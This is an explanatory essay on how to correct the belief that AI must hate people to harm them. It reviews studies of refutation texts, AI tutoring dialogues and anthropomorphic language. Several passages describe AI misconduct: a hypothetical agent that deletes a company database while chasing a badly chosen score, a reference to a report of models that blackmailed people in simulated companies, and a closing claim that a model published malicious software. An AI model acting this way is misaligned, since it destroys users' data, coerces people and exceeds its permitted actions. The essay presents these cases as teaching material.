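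Telling her that the agent was indifferent is better, but indifference explains only why nothing held the agent back, not why it deleted anything. She also needs to know what the agent was trying to do. Perhaps its developers scored it on how fast the software ran, deleting old records made the software faster, and losing data didn't lower the score. This would explain the deletion as fully as revenge would, and she could also use it to predict what the agent might do next.

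The warehouse experiment is an imperfect guide to this case because Johnson and Seifert replaced carelessness with malice, in the form of arson. A teacher who explains AI risk has to do the reverse and replace malice with something closer to carelessness. A badly chosen score may make a less vivid and satisfying story than an arsonist does, so their result doesn't show that indifference would be as effective a replacement.

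"AI isn't evil" also differs from "the closet was empty" because it is a claim about character. *Did he or didn't he?* gave people a list of statements about a man called John, including one that made him look bad, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and then retracted that statement for some of them. The evidence was mixed on whether the retracted statement still affected their impression of John. A plain denial may therefore change someone's general impression of AI but fail when they have an incident to explain.

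### Does repeating a myth strengthen it?

Some teachers avoid mentioning a misconception because they fear a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens people's belief in the false claim. One proposed explanation is that repeating a claim makes it familiar, and people mistake familiarity for truth.

The risk that repeating a myth will strengthen it is a poor reason to leave the myth out of a correction. Familiarity can make a claim seem more believable, and *Vaccination against misinformation* notes that retractions have occasionally seemed to increase people's reliance on false information, though other studies have found otherwise. In the experiment reported in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, people read news reports about invented events, and some of the corrections explicitly reminded them of the original false claim. The reminder reduced the claim's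 influence, and people remembered both the false cause and the true one better. The warehouse students showed no backfire effect either, since the denial slightly reduced their reliance on the false cause.

A teacher can therefore say "many people think a dangerous AI would have to hate us" as long as she then explains why it wouldn't. The evidence on reminders doesn't show that it is harmless to repeat the image of a hostile AI without a correction, as a headline or a slide with a glowing-eyed robot might do.

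### Predictions about AI

These findings suggest that a person who correctly attributes AI risk to indifference in a quiet test may attribute it to hostile motives again in other circumstances. No study of beliefs about AI appears to have tested this, so the following claims are predictions.

Suppose a researcher teaches people that a machine can be dangerous without being hostile, confirms that they can explain this, and then gives them three seconds to judge whether each of several statements is true. "A machine that hates people could hurt them" is true whether or not danger requires hostility. "A machine that hates nobody could kill people" is true only if danger doesn't require hostility. If the old idea survives, people should be slower and less accurate on the second statement. To meet the objection from Roberts and colleagues, the test also needs statements about AI that have nothing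 to do with hostility, such as "A computer has to be waterproof to do arithmetic". If haste causes as many errors on those, it has made people careless rather than revealed a surviving belief.

The warehouse design could test how people read about an AI incident with few changes. Everyone reads about the deleted database, and most people read an early report that the agent was taking revenge. Some of them later read only that it was not, while others also learn the cause, which is how the developers scored the agent. The prediction is that the denial alone will correct the misconception less than the denial with a cause. The questions should be indirect, such as why the agent also deleted the backups, because a direct question about whether AI is hostile could make the misconception look rarer than it is. In Johnson and Seifert's first experiment, almost two-thirds of the students referred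 to the flammable materials somewhere in their answers, but only 13 percent named them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire.

The prediction about frightened people has the weakest support, because none of these experiments frightened anyone. Fear might act like haste by leaving people less attention for second thoughts. But when Eisenkoeck repeated Rosset's experiment, people with less spare mental capacity did not see more intention, which counts against that reasoning. Researchers could test the prediction by giving people the same facts about an incident in either a calm or an alarming report.

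All three predictions assume that the person's first intuition was that AI would be hostile, which surveys have not established. Someone who started out believing that intelligence brings kindness may instead say, when rushed, that a superintelligent AI would never hurt anyone. Researchers would need to record what each person believed before the lesson and check whether rushing them brings back that belief or just produces more mistakes.

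## Refuting a misconception, in text and in dialogue

If a misconception can survive correction, a teacher can't count on erasing it, but she can try to make a better idea come to mind first. One way is a refutation text, which states a misconception, says it is wrong, and explains the correct account. A newer way is to have an AI chatbot discuss the misconception with the person who holds it. Researchers have tested both mainly on school science, myths about psychology, and conspiracy theories, so applying their results to beliefs about AI is an inference.

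### How a refutation text works

*Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives a short example of a refutation text. The example first states that many people believe the peregrine falcon is on the United States list of endangered and threatened species, then says that this is not true and that the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. An ordinary textbook passage, which researchers call an expository text, would mention only the 1999 removal.

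A longer refutation text has four steps. First, it states the misconception, which brings the reader's own belief to mind. Second, it says plainly that the belief is wrong. Third, it immediately gives the correct account, while the reader is still thinking about the old one. Fourth, it explains why the correct account fits better, usually by describing cause and effect. The falcon example leaves out this explanation, but a fact about a list hardly needs one.

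*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) describes one explanation of why refutation works, the Knowledge Revision Components framework. It assumes that an idea stays in long-term memory once learned, and that reading can bring it back to mind. A reader who has the old and new ideas in mind together can compare them and notice that they conflict. The two ideas then compete whenever the topic comes up again, and a good explanation helps the new one prevail. This fits the evidence that even physicists are slower to answer when their first intuition conflicts with physics.

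A reader of an expository text may never compare the correct account with her own idea, because she can fit the new information into what she already believes. Putting the two accounts side by side may not be enough either. Asterhan and Resnick (2019), in *Refutation texts and argumentation for conceptual change*, note that comparing a right and a wrong account has worked less well when learners weren't told which was wrong, especially for those who held the misconception.

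### How well refutation texts work

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons between a refutation text and another way of teaching the same material, usually an expository text. The comparisons included 3,869 people, and the average effect was *g* = 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text would do better than about 66 percent of the other group. Only five of the 44 comparisons favoured the other group.

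This estimate may be too high. The comparisons from journal articles averaged 0.45, but the six from dissertations averaged only 0.11, which was not reliably different from zero. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and a standard adjustment for missing studies lowered the overall effect to 0.28. Schroeder and Kucera did not think publication bias was a major problem, because their other tests found little sign of it.

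Danielson and colleagues preregistered a larger meta-analysis and looked harder for unpublished work. They found 71 articles, 18 of them unpublished, with 10,265 participants. Refutation texts increased accurate beliefs (*g* = 0.37) and reduced inaccurate ones (*g* = −0.38), although only ten studies measured inaccurate beliefs separately. Effects were slightly smaller in unpublished studies than in published ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. An effect between 0.3 and 0.4 seems a fair estimate, although the two meta-analyses draw on the same literature, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

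Results varied widely around the average. Danielson and colleagues calculated that the effect on accurate beliefs in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26, so a particular refutation text could do worse than an ordinary one. They examined 26 possible reasons for the variation, including the topic, how controversial it was, the readers' education, and the delay before the test, and none of them explained it. Anyone who writes a refutation text about AI should therefore test it rather than assume it will work.

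When participants read the text unsupervised and outside a course, the average effect on their scores afterwards was 0.24, which was not reliably different from zero. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct misconceptions through articles that people read at home. But the figure comes from only four studies, and an analysis of the change in readers' scores from before reading to after gave 0.58.

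Refutation texts had no reliable effect on attitudes (*g* = 0.08) or on positive or negative emotions, though only seven studies measured each. If this holds for AI, a text could correct someone's belief about how AI might do harm without changing how they feel about AI. That would suit a teacher who wants to explain the danger without telling people how worried to be.

### Two weeks later

Most refutation studies test a single topic, but Mason and Geller tested six in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*. They asked 95 undergraduates whether a common misconception about each topic was true, then gave each student refutation texts on three of the topics and expository texts on the other three. The two versions of each text were nearly identical, but only the refutation version stated the misconception and denied it.

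Before reading, students endorsed 61 percent of the misconceptions that the refutation texts would address and 66 percent of those that the expository texts would address. Immediately afterwards, they endorsed 21 and 40 percent, and two weeks later, 29 and 45 percent. By then, endorsement was still 32 percentage points lower than before reading for the refutation texts and 21 points lower for the expository texts. The refutation texts' few sentences about the misconception therefore improved the two-week result by about 11 points, though the expository texts also worked fairly well without them.

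Students also rated how surprising and how confusing they found each text. Surprise predicted whether they changed their minds, but confusion did not. Among students who had believed a misconception, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale almost tripled the odds that they rejected it immediately afterwards, and nearly doubled the odds two weeks later.

Surprise may explain a small part of the refutation texts' effect in this study. The texts raised surprise by 0.60 on a standardised scale, and each unit of surprise predicted 0.07 more change, so the effect through surprise was about 0.04 (0.60 × 0.07). The rest of the texts' effect was 0.19. Mason and Geller also did not control how surprised the students were, so surprise may have been a sign that a reader had noticed the conflict rather than what changed her mind.

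Changing what people say about a statement is easier than getting them to apply the new idea elsewhere, which researchers call transfer. In three experiments, *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts* found that readers could apply their revised knowledge to a new text they read soon afterwards, but not to one they read after a longer gap. Someone who reads a refutation of a misconception about AI on Monday may therefore not think of it when she reads about an AI incident on Friday.

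### Shallow tests and stubborn ideas

Some of this evidence concerns isolated false beliefs, which are easier to correct than misconceptions. *Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology* (Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik, 2023) found that teaching designed to produce conceptual change had large effects compared with traditional teaching, and that refutation text was the most effective single method. But these effects depended strongly on sample size and publication bias. The most effective lessons were about simpler topics, such as the human circulatory system. A striking number of studies tested only whether students had learned more facts, not whether they had restructured an idea.

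A shallow test about AI might ask only whether an AI system must hate people to hurt them. A reader could answer correctly just by remembering a sentence from the text.

Asterhan and Resnick chose a harder subject, biological evolution, and a more demanding test. They note that earlier studies of complex misconceptions had found positive effects less often. One hundred Israeli undergraduates with no university background in the exact or life sciences read either a refutation text or an expository text about natural selection. The students then explained how particular animals' traits had evolved and justified their answers to true-or-false questions.

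On average, readers of the refutation text gained 43 percent of the marks still available to them, while the other group gained nothing (*d* = 0.92, a measure like *g*). After a week, the gains were 46 and 9 percent (*d* = 0.95). The advantage also appeared when students had to write a full explanation from scratch, which is harder to do by remembering a sentence. Some students discussed wrong answers in pairs for up to 20 minutes after reading, but the researchers were surprised to find that this added nothing to the gains.

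This study is a better guide to AI than one about falcons, because one of the ideas its text refuted was that animals change intentionally, as if ducks had developed webbed feet because they needed to swim. People who imagine a hostile machine also explain an outcome by what someone wanted. But evolution has no goal, while an AI system may have one. A reader of a text about AI has to give up the idea that hatred is necessary for harm but keep the idea that the system is pursuing something, which could be harder to learn.

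### A refutation text about AI

The left column below contains a text about the belief that AI would have to hate us to hurt us. The right column explains what each part is for.

| Text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Many people think that an AI system would have to hate us to hurt us. | States the misconception, so that readers who believe it recognise their own view |
| That is wrong. | Says clearly which idea is false |
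| An AI system can hurt people just because their safety does not count towards its goal. | Gives the correct account while the misconception is still in mind |
| Imagine a system that controls a dam and is scored only on how much money the electricity earns. One afternoon the price jumps, so the system opens the gates. The sudden rush of water drowns people who are swimming downstream. The swimmers made no difference to the score, so they made no difference to the decision. | Explains what caused the harm, so that removing hatred does not leave a gap |
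| The system would have opened the gates at the same moment if the river had been empty. If it hated people, it would have waited for swimmers, even if that meant selling the electricity for less. | Shows why indifference fits the case better than hatred |
| So when you hear that an AI system has hurt someone, ask what it was trying to achieve and whether harm to people counted against that. | Gives readers a question to use on new cases |
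| None of this tells you how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Experts disagree about that. | Keeps the lesson separate from the size of the risk |

The text contains the main features that *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* lists for a good refutation: explicit statements that the misconception is false and that the new idea is true, and enough support for the new idea, such as a causal explanation. The last two rows are additions for this topic.

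The text omits the claim that AI systems never behave in a hostile way, because some models do write hostile things. It also omits the statement that the system didn't mean to drown anyone, because readers might take that as an excuse. A sceptical reader might object that no sensible engineer would build such a dam. She may be right, but her objection is about how likely the accident is, and she has already accepted that the accident would not require hatred.

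A weaker version only denies the myth:

> Many people think that an AI system would have to hate us to hurt us. This is a myth. An AI system does not need to hate us to be dangerous.

Unlike "AI isn't evil," this at least denies that danger requires hatred. But it doesn't explain why else a machine would hurt anyone, and in the warehouse-fire experiment, denying one cause without offering another had little effect.

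However, the evidence against short denials is less clear than it seems. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues on myths about the brain. Some participants read a myth followed only by "This statement is false", while others also read an explanation of one to three sentences. The bare denial reduced belief just as much, and the effects were similar a week and a month later. The review calls this finding "highly puzzling".

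One possible reason is that many brain myths are isolated beliefs. Someone who learns that we use more than 10 percent of our brains may not need anything to replace the old belief, whereas someone who gives up the idea of a hostile machine does need a replacement. Another possibility is that the outcome depends on the test. *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts* found that people who had read refutation texts wrote better explanations than people who had read ordinary ones, but did no better on true-or-false questions. The meta-analyses found no general difference between kinds of question, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, readers of the two versions of the AI text might do equally well on a true-or-false quiz, while readers of the full version would do better at explaining a new incident.

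### From conspiracy theories to AI tutors

A text gives every reader the same argument, whereas a tutor can ask why a person believes something and respond to those reasons. Few organisations could afford a tutor for every reader. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues tried using a language model instead. Over two thousand people who believed a conspiracy theory told the model why, and it argued against their reasons in three rounds of conversation. Their belief fell by roughly 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Participants also became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories.

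In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) applied the method to psychology. They asked 375 adults to rate 16 myths, such as the claim that we use only 10 percent of our brains, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each participant explained why they believed the myth they had rated highest. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first discussed the myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for three rounds, the second read a textbook-style passage about it, and the third chatted with the same model about something else, such as cats and dogs. The table shows the average belief of those who completed every survey.

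| Group | Before | Immediately after | After 10 days | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| AI dialogue about something else | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The dialogue reduced belief more than the passage did, both immediately and after 10 days. After two months the difference was no longer statistically significant, and Corbett and Tangen concluded that the two groups had converged. That conclusion is too strong, since the gap had narrowed only from about 10 points immediately after the lesson to about 9 points two months later. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* that the original analysis did not estimate the change in the gap or the uncertainty of that change.

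The dialogue's advantage over the unrelated chat shrank from 33 points to 18. About two-thirds of this happened because the unrelated-chat group came to believe the myths less, perhaps because answering the survey had made them curious. The other third came from people in the dialogue group drifting back towards the myths. The dialogue group's belief fell by 34 points in total over two months, but it would probably have fallen by about 14 points without the dialogue.

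The trial does not show that a dialogue is better than a good refutation text, because Corbett and Tangen's passages addressed the myths only indirectly and so were closer to expository texts. Belief in the other myths also hardly differed between the groups, so the correction did not spread. If beliefs about AI are as separate as these myths, a dialogue about hostile machines would not correct the belief that cleverness makes machines kind.

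Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, tested dialogue on physics students, many of whom still had basic misconceptions about force after half a semester of teaching. The students took a 30-question test and explained the reasoning behind their wrong answers. One group then discussed those answers with GPT-4o for up to 40 minutes, while the control group discussed the history of physics with it. Afterwards, both groups took a different test of the same concepts.

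Both groups had scored about 51 percent on the first test. On the second, the students who had discussed their mistakes scored 73 percent and the control group 63 percent. The analysis covered 141 students. Since the control group did not discuss its mistakes, the result shows that the discussion helped, but not that it worked better than a text or a human tutor would have. All the testing took place in one session, so the trial did not measure whether the gains lasted.

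The researchers had told the students to treat the AI as a peer rather than a teacher, because it could get up to 40 percent of the questions wrong. It answered 59 percent of the first test correctly when given descriptions of the diagrams and 49 percent when given the diagrams themselves. Some early evidence suggested that students' improvement did not depend on whether the AI had been right. Perhaps explaining and defending an answer helps in itself. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, so whether those mistakes affect learning matters less now.

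Correcting a belief is also different from teaching someone to judge new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found, as its full title states, that such dialogues "build no lasting discernment skills". This is another reason to test people on cases the lesson did not mention.

### Facts or conversation?

The 2024 study did not establish why the conversations worked. People may have found the evidence convincing, trusted a machine to be neutral, or enjoyed a patient conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults.

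Most of the changes made little difference. The dialogues still worked when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, when they told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them, and when the AI's replies were half as long. A single message that responded to the person's own reasons also worked. Only telling the AI to persuade without using evidence or reasoning substantially weakened the effect.

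In that version, the AI still told people that their theory was false, so it was something like a bare denial in a friendly conversation. Its weak effect is evidence against relying on denial alone, at least for beliefs that people have reasons for. The second experiment also included a control group that discussed something unrelated, so extreme ratings drifting back towards the middle can't fully explain the result. However, the main measure in both experiments came immediately after the conversation.

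If one tailored message is enough, the gap between text and dialogue is smaller than it seems. Corbett and Tangen mention a study by Dersch and colleagues in which refutation texts that addressed each teacher's earlier answers changed more minds than a standard refutation did. A speaker on AI could do something similar on a small scale by asking listeners to write down why they think a machine would or wouldn't be dangerous, then giving each listener whichever of several prepared texts best fits the answer. A listener who says that a machine can't hurt us without feelings needs a different text from a listener who expects a rebellion.

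Asking people why they believe a misconception could make it harder to correct. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons in support of the misinformation. Participants in the conspiracy dialogues were also asked for such reasons, yet the dialogues still worked, perhaps because the AI then answered those reasons. A teacher who collects her listeners' reasons and then gives her usual talk could be less persuasive than if she had not asked.

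### When an AI system explains AI danger

An AI system is an awkward choice for correcting people's beliefs about the danger of AI. The company that built it has an interest in what the public thinks, and a listener who believes that machines are hostile has good reason to distrust a machine that says otherwise. A hostile system could also claim to be harmless, so a chatbot's statements about its own motives are very weak evidence about them.

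But anyone can judge the argument against the misconception without taking the chatbot's word for it. They can work out for themselves whether the dam system would need to hate swimmers to drown them. People need to trust a chatbot much less when it keeps to examples like this than when it talks about itself.

Some indirect evidence suggests that distrust need not prevent learning. Telling people about the AI's persuasive aim did not noticeably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs, and the physics students learned from an AI they knew was unreliable. In Corbett and Tangen's trial, trust in AI was almost unrelated to how much people changed their minds (a correlation of 0.04). However, none of these experiments was about AI itself. Someone who thinks a chatbot is sometimes wrong about physics can still regard it as neutral on that subject, but it is hard to regard a chatbot as neutral about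 whether chatbots are dangerous.

Listeners who already trust AI pose a different problem. When a chatbot patiently explains how a machine could harm people, they may take its patience as proof that clever machines are kind. The chatbot could then reinforce that misconception while correcting another.

A more serious concern is that a persuasive AI could also change people's opinions on questions that have no agreed answer. Corbett and Tangen cite research in which language models shifted attitudes on disputed political issues as effectively as human experts did. A chatbot that begins by explaining indifference could easily then persuade someone that catastrophe is likely, or that it isn't. In the conspiracy experiments, informing worked about as well as persuading, so a teacher loses little by instructing the AI to inform. She should also tell it not to argue for any estimate of the risk.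 She could even have it draft a single reply to each listener's reasons, and check that reply herself before the listener sees it.

Researchers could measure how much the source matters by giving everyone the same refutation text and varying only whether it is labeled as written by a person or an AI system. They should first record whether each reader expects machines to be hostile or kind. An AI label could make the first group more suspicious and the second more trusting, and the two effects might otherwise cancel out in the average.

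## Explaining the machinery and avoiding human terms

A refutation text states a misconception to correct it. Two other popular remedies for anthropomorphism don't mention the misconception. Some teachers explain how AI models work, hoping that people who understand the machinery will stop imagining a mind inside it. Others describe the models without human terms, so that readers have less reason to start imagining one. Researchers have tested both remedies for misconceptions about AI, but they have mostly measured whether people attribute thoughts and feelings to AI, not whether people think AI must be hostile to do harm.

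### The greenhouse explanation

The best-known evidence for teaching a mechanism comes from climate science. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, which gives off energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb much of this light, so the energy takes longer to escape into space and the planet warms. *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (Ranney and Clark, 2016) found that almost no Americans knew this. Between 2 and 45 minutes of teaching lastingly improved people's understanding and made both liberals and conservatives more willing to accept climate change.

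Other kinds of information changed people's minds too. In one experiment, seven relevant statistics increased acceptance. In another, misleading statistics reduced it and made people much less confident in what they knew.

Later tests had mixed results. In a different laboratory, Joslyn and Demnitz (2020) found that a version of the explanation increased the amount people would give to a climate cause, especially among conservatives. But Taube, Ranney and colleagues ran four studies with 845 people for *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts* and found that explaining the mechanism did not always raise acceptance. When it did, it worked no better than describing the consequences of global warming. Ranney also helped write the original paper, so the less encouraging result does not come from researchers who opposed the approach.

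In an experiment with 140 people, reported in *Addressing Global Warming Denialism*, Rotman, Weber and Perkins (2020) gave one group a text about the mechanism of global warming, another a text about its consequences, and a third no text. Readers of the mechanism text averaged 7.8 out of 10 on a knowledge quiz, compared with 6.8 for those who read nothing. Their average belief in human-caused warming was no higher, at 5.91 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.00.

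Rotman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the explanation changed beliefs indirectly. Readers of the mechanism text were more likely to report that their understanding had changed, and people who reported this also believed more strongly in global warming, particularly if they were conservative. But the second link is only a correlation, and people who already believed in global warming may have been more willing to say they had learned something. Average belief was also already so high that the text had little room to raise it.

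The evidence on understanding is stronger. In a second experiment, 270 students explained the greenhouse effect in their own words before and after watching a video, and coders rated the explanations from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 1.98 to 3.18 after a video about the mechanism, and from 1.99 to 2.54 after one about consequences. Less than 1 percent of their wording matched the video's script, so the students were not just reciting it.

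A short explanation of a mechanism therefore seems to improve understanding more reliably than it changes opinions. That may be enough for AI, since a teacher can explain how an AI that isn't hostile could still cause harm, without trying to change people's estimates of the risk.

The comparison with climate may still be too hopeful, because many of Ranney and Clark's participants probably lacked knowledge rather than holding a misconception. Someone who pictures a hostile machine already has an explanation of the danger, and a new one has to compete with it. Some people do have misconceptions about the climate, though, and in a Swiss survey that Taube and colleagues describe, more than a third of respondents named the ozone hole as the main cause of the greenhouse effect.

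### Which machinery?

The greenhouse explanation describes how the danger arises, but popular explanations of AI usually describe how a language model produces text. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain why an AI agent would delete a company's database. To understand that, a listener needs to know the agent's goal and what that goal left out.

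A climate teacher would make a similar mistake by explaining how a car engine turns petrol into motion. Her students would understand engines better but still not know why exhaust gases warm the planet. For AI, the equivalent of explaining the greenhouse effect is giving an example like the factory planner or the dam, in which people can follow each step from the goal to the harm. The existing experiments on explaining AI, however, used explanations of how the technology works, like the engine lesson.

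### Machines, tools and companions

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos about language models, each just under five minutes long. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. After "My favorite summer activity is going to the", for example, it might predict "beach" or "mountains". The tool video covered what models are useful for and how to word a request. In the companion video, the narrator compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

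In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Those who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups combined. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so its viewers had also raised their ratings of capacities it didn't mention.

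| Kind of capacity | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The machine video did not lower the ratings, which is disappointing for anyone who hopes that explaining next-word prediction will reduce anthropomorphism. However, there may have been little anthropomorphism to reduce. People who had not seen the companion video already gave emotional capacities an average of 1.62, close to the lowest possible score. Cognitive ratings had more room to fall, but they covered abilities such as doing computations and remembering things, and learning how a model works gives viewers no obvious reason to deny that it has those abilities.

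Watching any of the videos raised people's confidence in their ratings from 4.47 to 4.95 on a seven-point scale. The machine and tool groups became more confident even though their ratings did not detectably change. A lesson on how AI works could therefore make people more confident in their view of AI without changing that view.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people, and the companion video again raised the ratings. This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. One answer stated that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then stated that the area was closed to divers.

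Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, whichever video they had watched. The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. Agreement fell from 85 percent for consistent answers to 62 percent for contradictory ones across all groups, and from 87 to 57 percent among people who had watched the machine video.

Knowing how a model produces text therefore seems to have made people more alert to a visible fault. This is useful, but only to a limited extent for AI risk. Participants in general were no better at resisting Theta's false answers than its true ones, since they had no way to tell them apart, and an agent that competently pursues a badly chosen goal may never contradict itself.

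### The same facts in different words

The three videos differed in their claims as well as their wording. A narrator who says a chatbot truly cares about its users is making a claim about chatbots, and viewers may have believed it. To find out whether vocabulary matters by itself, researchers have to keep the content the same.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 718 American adults who had no background in computer science. Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. Half of the texts used human terms and half did not. To remove these terms, the researchers replaced verbs associated with humans, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also rewrote sentences in which the AI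 did something so that people used the AI to do it.

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, and whether AI is good for society, among other things. The effect of the wording is the difference between the average changes in the two versions. Agreement that humans could lose control of AI fell by 0.29 points among people who read about language models in human terms and by 0.41 among those who read the plain version. For recommendation systems, it fell by 0.75 with human terms and by 0.69 without them. Averaged over the two technologies, the effect of human terms was (−0.29 − 0.75) / 2 − (−0.41 − 0.69) / 2 = 0.03 points on a five-point scale, which is practically nothing.

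The researchers judged how strongly such results favour "no effect" using Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are under two hypotheses. For loss of control the Bayes factor was 7.14, meaning the results were about seven times as probable if wording had no effect as if it had the kind of effect the researchers considered plausible. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 88 percent confident in no effect (7.14 / 8.14). Hou and colleagues treat anything below 3 as inconclusive, so the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI will teach children as well as human teachers do.

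Using human terms also made no apparent difference to how much responsibility readers assigned to users, developers or the AI itself. The results therefore don't support the worry that such terms encourage people to blame the machine instead of the company behind it.

The evidence is weaker for language models alone, where the Bayes factor for loss of control was only 1.94. The experiment also tested only one reading session. Hearing for years that chatbots think and want things might affect people in a way that one session can't reveal, and even a small effect could matter across a whole population.

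Other researchers have found much the same. Hou and colleagues report that Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) found that describing AI products in human terms had no overall effect on people's trust in them, although the effect may depend on the product and the wording. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described AI with either human or computational metaphors. The framing did not affect the mental capacities they attributed to language models. Stone's published summary gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how small an effect the study could have detected.

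Perhaps readers attribute a mind to the model even when the text doesn't, as viewers of Heider and Simmel's film did with moving triangles. A reader who believes that chatbots think may take "the model processes the problem" as a stiff way of saying that it thinks. Removing "thinks" would then change little, because the new wording offers no other explanation of what the model does.

### What the risk-focused text changed

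Hou and colleagues needed to show that reading could change opinions about AI at all, so they gave another 97 participants a text about the dangers of AI. The text combined excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's report on models that blackmailed people in simulated companies. The table shows the average changes, in points on a five-point scale.

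| Opinion | Risk-focused text | Range across the four other texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans could lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.29 to −0.75 |

The text clearly made people more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The result for loss of control is harder to interpret. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the questions after the reading were more extreme than those before it. For example, participants first considered whether people might rely too much on AI, and later whether people might become unable to switch it off. Hou and colleagues compared the risk group only with its own earlier answers and found the result inconclusive. But agreement fell least in this group, which suggests that the text may have made its readers more worried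 about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

The paper also reports "strong evidence" that people described a chatbot in more human terms after reading about the dangers of AI. If so, warnings about AI might encourage the humanlike view of it that teachers want to correct. But the Bayes factor was only 2.671, enough to move someone from even odds to about 73 percent confidence, and the paper's own appendix would classify that as inconclusive. Participants also described different conversations before and after reading, so some of the change could come from the pictures they were shown.

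A text's substance apparently matters much more than its vocabulary. But the risk-focused text was not a test of explaining indifference, and nobody asked its readers whether they now pictured an indifferent machine or a hostile one. They could have become more worried while keeping the misconception of a hostile machine, or even because of it.

### Should anyone say that an AI has goals?

Critics of human terms have reasons that don't depend on these experiments. The linguist Emily Bender objects to calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests the model perceives things. Others argue that such language makes people overestimate what AI can do, so that institutions, such as police forces using facial recognition, trust it with decisions it should not make. Bender and Inie were among the researchers who tested the effect on trust in 2024, and the title of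 their paper gives "probabilistic automation" as an alternative to "AI".

Accuracy is a good reason to choose a word carefully, even if the choice has no measurable effect on readers. A scientist, for example, would not call a whale a fish even if doing so didn't seem to mislead her audience.

People who defend talk of goals also argue that it is accurate. Dennett's intentional stance justifies such talk when it is the most effective way to predict what a system will do. Knowing that a chess program is trying to win helps a player anticipate its next move, while a list of its calculations would be useless to her. The same should hold for an AI agent that tries one method, fails, and tries another until it finishes its task. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, the phrase "the model aims to accomplish Y" is acceptable if it refers to a particular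 objective.

Chen and colleagues quote that post as an example of presenting AI as a companion, next to an advertisement for a chatbot "who cares". Grouping the two is a mistake when explaining AI risk, because a system can aim at something without caring about anyone, and listeners have to understand this about indifference. A teacher who avoids talking about both aiming and caring because they sound human can't describe what a system aims at, which she needs to do to explain the danger.

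Removing an AI's agency from a sentence can also make the sentence less accurate. Suppose an AI agent deletes a database without anyone asking it to. After the second kind of edit in the experiment, the sentence would say that someone used the agent to delete the database, and a reader could reasonably conclude that a person did it on purpose. The edit works well for a recommendation system that a company runs to sell more products, but badly for an agent that chose its own method.

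The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much depends on which human terms they mean. A teacher can say that a system "aims" at a high score if she also explains what the score measures and how the system acts to raise it. "Resents" and "longs for" are not useful in this way, because they would lead people to expect things that the system's goal gives them no reason to expect. "Wants" is borderline because it predicts the factory planner's choice well, but a listener may think it means a feeling, so a teacher who uses it should explain that it doesn't.

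### From "just autocomplete" to harmless

A listener who learns that a language model predicts the next word may wrongly conclude that it is just autocomplete, and therefore harmless. This can happen even when the explanation corrects an earlier belief that the model has feelings.

A description of how a system works does not limit what the system can do. A chess program only does arithmetic, yet it beats grandmasters. A language model that writes "delete all records" in a chat window has only produced a sentence, but if a computer runs the model's output as commands, that sentence deletes the records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software by producing text.

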